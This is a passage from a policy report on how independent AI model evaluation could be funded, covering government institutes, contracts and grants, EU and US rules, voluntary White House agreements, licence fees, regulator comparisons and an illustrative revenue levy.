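Taxes solve the free-rider problem because people cannot opt out and leave others to pay. AISI costs less than £1 a year for each person in Britain. Government also has information that donors cannot buy. AISI points out that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise, which may include secret intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon and what is holding them back.

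Like METR, however, AISI and CAISI need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. A larger budget would still help them test models that anyone can download or buy.

Politics is the bigger worry in the US. CAISI's director lost the job in April 2026 within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and because the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders would have little chance of noticing softened findings.

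Britain's institute has been more stable, but ministers changed its priorities too. When they renamed it in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Congress has not settled how much money the American centre needs. IFP estimated that even a minimal version would need $26 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the centre in law with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because the centre's exact needs could not be known, according to FedScoop. A separate draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the trade blog Tech Jack Solutions.

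At $2.4 million per model, $20 million would pay for eight evaluations and $100 million for 41, if the centre did nothing else. But an authorisation only allows Congress to spend the money, and the centre would get none until a separate spending law provided it. OpenAI has also asked for more support for the centre, which is probably a good sign, though a tax-funded evaluator should not need an endorsement from a company it tests.

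Public pay is a problem in both countries because frontier developers offer far more. AISI has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, and US pay rules keep most civil servants below $200,000. A government can partly compensate with interesting work and access to secrets.

### When government should test, contract or give grants

Governments do not have to write every test themselves. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes four ways to develop an evaluation: government staff write it, government works with a contractor, a third party writes it with a grant, or the AI developer writes it.

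The paper sorts the candidates in two steps, using nine criteria to judge whether they are capable of the work and suitable for it. An organisation can easily be one without the other. A developer may know more than anyone about how to draw out its model's hidden skills, but it has a conflict of interest. A new nonprofit may have no such conflict but lack a safe place to keep information about pathogens.

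Under this sorting, government has the strongest case for writing dangerous-capability tests itself when the questions are secret. The clearest example is a test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons, because a good question might reveal how a weapon works. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic on such tests.

A contract makes more sense when officials know what they want but lack the people to build it. They could, for example, order a simulated hospital network with 40 computers and active defenders, inspect it on delivery and refuse to pay if it did not work. They would have plenty of contractors to choose from. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions that the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI complained that many evaluations do not measure how often models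 create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. A contract could require both measurements.

Grants are better than contracts when nobody knows which test will work. A government could give five teams $400,000 each to find a way to measure whether a model hides its abilities, and expect three or four of them to fail. Officials would find it hard to write a contract for that work because they could not describe the finished product. However, grants give the government less control over what it gets.

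Developers should still write some tests, particularly those that need access to a model during training, but the government would then want someone else to check them. Thurnherr and colleagues note that developing a test and conducting it are sometimes hard to separate. A government that pays an outside body to write a good test may therefore lose much of the benefit if the developer decides how hard to try when running it.

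The paper also recommends public tools, clear guidelines, accreditation for evaluators, and help introducing evaluators to developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one independent body accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by developers or by vendors the developers selected. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of AISI and METR, but a clearinghouse could help the many evaluators who lack the reputation of those two organisations.

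If a single clearinghouse both accredits and funds evaluators, an evaluator that annoyed it could lose its accreditation and funding at once. Instead, one body could keep the list of qualified evaluators while another chose among them and paid. This would cost slightly more to administer but would give evaluators somewhere to appeal.

### Laws that create demand without funding it

A law can also require an evaluation and leave the developer to pay for it. The EU comes closest to this. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but does not require outside evaluators. Developers that sign the code of practice for these models promise to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for severe risks, in addition to their own tests.

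The promise has two important exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. The second exception is sensible because there may be no qualified evaluator to hire. But it makes the duty weakest for the risks with the fewest experts, and the code provides no money to train more. A levy or grant programme to train evaluators would strengthen the legal duty without any change to its wording.

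OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. Signatories choose and pay their own evaluators, so the code has the same weakness as any other arrangement in which the developer pays.

American states mostly do not require outside tests. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required annual third-party audits. The state later adopted SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report how far they used third-party evaluators. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

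New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which normally recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. If the department charges AI developers the same way, New York will have a small levy on them, though the money would fund supervision and not necessarily model testing.

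Another California bill, SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have had the state approve private verifiers to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Because developers would have paid for certification, a verifier that was slightly easier to satisfy could have expected more customers, so the state would have needed to inspect the verifiers' work as well as their applications.

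Congress could override state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would do so for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Two days before the draft appeared, OpenAI published its own blueprint, which would turn recent and pending state laws into a federal standard, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology. A federal law could create more demand for evaluation than differing state laws do, but it could create less if it overrode them for three years and put only a weak federal duty in their place.

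### The White House framework and accord

The current federal arrangements are voluntary. An executive order at the start of June 2026 led to a framework that the White House finished by early August. The blogger Goryachev lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants and describes the main commitment as testing up to 30 days before public release. If the participants submitted 20 models a year, testing them would cost $48 million by the previous section's estimate, nearly five times CAISI's regular budget. The government would have to run much cheaper tests, or the developers would have to do most of the work.

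A second agreement followed on September 29. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" check whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports.

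The accord appears to have each company pick and pay its own auditor. This resembles an American company's financial audit, but without the legal duty or the separate body that inspects audit firms. An auditor could find that the controls work as designed without testing what the model can do. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

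The accord says that Congress may later turn its steps into law. Curi reported in September that few people expected quick action from Washington, and quoted Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who criticized the companies' voluntary efforts as "only based on their goodwill". The November elections may have changed the chances of quick action. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that the industry coalition Chamber of Progress wants the new Congress to act after Democrats take the majority in January.

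Congress has dozens of AI bills before it, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two proposals from October: a Senate framework for catastrophic AI risks and a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers. The House draft could lead developers to pay for more testing by making them liable for more of the harm.

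| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require outside evaluation? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | No, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself | The developer for its own tests, the EU for the Office's |
| EU code of practice | In use and voluntary | Yes, for signatories, with exceptions | The developer |
| California SB 53 | In force | No, only disclosure | The developer, if it chooses a test |
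| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | The developer for compliance |
| California SB 813 | Stalled | Only for developers that want certification | The developer |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Not law | Would fund CAISSI | Taxpayers |
| White House framework | In use and voluntary | Testing before release | Taxpayers for any government tests, the developer for its own |
| White House accord | Signed and voluntary | An outside auditor of internal controls | Presumably the developer |

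### From licensing proposals to a licence fee

An operating licence would create demand much more reliably. In the earlier example, the developer that bore only 3% of the possible harm would not buy a $3 million test. If a licence required the test before the developer could release a model that brought in $50 million a week, the developer would pay immediately, whatever its share of the harm.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and could audit them. Neither proposal became law.

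The same two senators introduced a narrower bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those that did not at least $1 million a day. In practice, this would be close to an operating licence. If Congress does not pass the bill before the present Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would probably have to introduce it again.

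The bill would use the department's money, but a licence can easily carry a fee. The previous section estimated that evaluating 20 models a year would cost $96 million, including permanent staff and secure facilities. A licensing body could cover that by charging $4.8 million per application. The developer would pay the government, which would choose the evaluator. This removes the most troubling part of developer-pays, but it ties the evaluator's income to the number of releases. If developers released only ten models the next year, the body would lose half its income while most of its costs continued.

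### Drug, nuclear and bank fees

Regulators in other industries have charged the businesses they supervise for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year to review a new drug application with clinical data, almost the same as the invented AI fee. Fees pay for roughly two thirds of its work on human drugs. Congress renews the fee law every five years, after the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry. The FDA's own employees and advisers judge the drug, so a company cannot choose a more lenient reviewer.

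The negotiations give companies a say in how the FDA works. When Congress introduced the fees in 1992, companies got review deadlines in return. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed the analysis. Even if the finding is right, it is evidence about deadlines, not fees, and the study does not count the patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner.

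The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills them about $300 for each hour an inspector works and charges each operating reactor an annual fee of over $5 million. The Commission sets these rates under rules from Congress. At least two of its own inspectors work at each nuclear plant, and it normally reassigns them within seven years so that they do not become too close to the staff. These resident inspectors are a better model for embedded AI evaluators than the consultants a developer hires, because the plant cannot dismiss them.

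These arrangements do not prevent every mistake. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had let the plant postpone an inspection by several weeks, and its own inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's fee income did not cause this mistake, and a tax-funded regulator could have made the same one.

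Banking provides better evidence of the danger of relying on a few payers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges the national banks it supervises according to their assets and employs its own examiners. A similar agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, supervised savings banks and got 12% to 15% of its income from one of them, Washington Mutual. A Senate investigation found that the agency had been far too deferential to Washington Mutual, whose 2008 failure was the largest of any bank in US history. The mortgage lender Countrywide had also been able to switch to the agency from another regulator in 2007. Congress later abolished the agency.

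In a more careful comparison in 2014, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's rating. The two take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, using the same rating scale. These banks pay their state regulator for supervision but not the federal examiners, so fees might explain some of the difference. State officials also worry more about local jobs and lending, which could explain it just as well.

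| Field | Who sets the charge? | Who employs the inspector? | Evidence of industry influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Congress, after the FDA negotiates with companies | The FDA | Possible safety cost of negotiated deadlines |
| Nuclear plants | The NRC, under a law that makes it recover its costs | The NRC | A delayed inspection to spare a plant's owner money |
| National banks | The Comptroller | The Comptroller | Strongest at a sister agency that relied on one large bank |

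All of these regulators employ their own inspectors and have legal recourse if a business refuses entry. The Gujarat reform was similar in that a factory could neither choose its auditor nor withhold the auditor's fee. Who pays seems to matter less when the payer cannot choose, dismiss or exclude the inspector, but it still matters if one payer is so large that the regulator fears losing it.

### An illustrative levy

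A levy can raise a steady amount without charging for each model. Suppose a government sets one to raise $120 million a year. The $96 million above would cover 20 evaluations and their permanent costs, and the other $24 million would go into a reserve. After five years without an emergency, the reserve could fund a full year's work.

The levy needs a fair measure of size. A charge on capital spending misses developers that rent their computers, and a charge on profit misses developers that lose money. The EU's fee for supervising very large online platforms has the second problem. It is capped at 0.05% of a platform's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta and TikTok challenged the way the Commission calculated their fees, and an EU court ruled in 2025 that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure. A legislature that wants an AI levy should therefore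 put the formula in the law itself.

Revenue from frontier models is a reasonable alternative. Let *B* be the budget, *R* a developer's annual revenue from these models and *E* an amount that every developer can earn free of charge. The rate *r* is the budget divided by all the revenue above that amount:

r = B / Σ max(R − E, 0)

The table uses five invented developers and exempts each one's first $1 billion of revenue. Their chargeable revenue totals $116 billion, so raising $120 million requires a rate of about 0.103%.

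| Developer | Revenue from frontier models | Chargeable revenue | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $59 billion | $61.0 million |
| B | $40 billion | $39 billion | $40.3 million |
| C | $15 billion | $14 billion | $14.5 million |
| D | $5 billion | $4 billion | $4.1 million |
| E | $0.5 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $120.5 billion | $116 billion | About $120 million |

If the developers passed on the whole cost, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by two cents. Deciding what counts as revenue from frontier models would be the hard part. A company that sells access to a model can easily report that revenue, but one that builds the model into a search engine or an office program would have to estimate how much of its income came from the model, and would prefer a low estimate.

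The levy would also depend heavily on A, which pays just over half. If A stopped selling models, the rate for the others would double to 0.21% and B's bill would rise to $82 million. The reserve could cover the gap for a year or two while the legislature adjusted the rate. A could threaten to move some of its business abroad, although it could not simply withdraw, as it could from a voluntary fund. Basing the levy on sales in the country, wherever the developer has its headquarters, would weaken that threat.

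### Barriers to entry, capture and slow rules

Critics of licensing often argue that it protects large companies from new competitors, and they have a good point about fixed fees. If the five invented developers each released four models a year and covered the $120 million with a fee of $6 million per model, each would owe $24 million, which is 0.04% of A's revenue and 4.8% of E's. This difference may help explain why some large developers have been willing to accept licences.

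The levy answers this objection fairly well, because E pays nothing. E should still have to submit any model powerful enough to be dangerous, since a small company can train one, but the fund would pay for the test. Even with an exemption from the levy, E would have to spend staff time on the evaluation and might lose a few weeks of sales. A licence should therefore apply only above a high capability threshold, so that ordinary start-ups never need one.

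The people who set that threshold will face pressure from developers. According to Goryachev, the White House framework gave developers a role in setting it, among other things. Developers can also offer jobs to a regulator's staff or overwhelm the regulator with technical arguments that few outsiders can check. A levy makes the evaluator less dependent on each developer's goodwill, but the evaluator would still rely on A for half its income, a far larger share than Washington Mutual's regulator received from Washington Mutual.

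A fixed legal formula would help, because neither A nor the evaluator could bargain over the amount. It would also help to require the evaluator to publish every result that is safe to publish, and to guarantee its budget for several years regardless of who wins elections. A could still lobby the legislature to cut the rate. But tax funding has the same weakness, and CAISSI's recent history suggests that an evaluator can lose its independence without taking any industry money.

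The complaint that rules are too slow is harder to answer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. A law that named particular tests would be out of date before it took effect. Legislators can avoid some of this problem by specifying only who must admit an evaluator, who pays and what the developer must publish, and letting the evaluator update the tests as models change.

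Even a regulator that works quickly may not know what a passing result means. AISI wrote after its first year that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a model as safe. This is a strong argument against making a licence depend on a pass mark, but a much weaker one against a licence that requires the developer to complete the test, publish the findings that are safe to release and explain its decision. The government could keep a separate power to stop a release in an extreme case. It should also avoid a deadline like the FDA's, or at least let evaluators extend it if they find something alarming near the end.

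A national licence also cannot stop people from downloading a model released abroad. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. If a licence kept a dangerous American model off the market, a similar open model might be available within a year. The delay would still give software companies time to repair their products. The evaluator could test the open model without anyone's permission but would still need money to do so.
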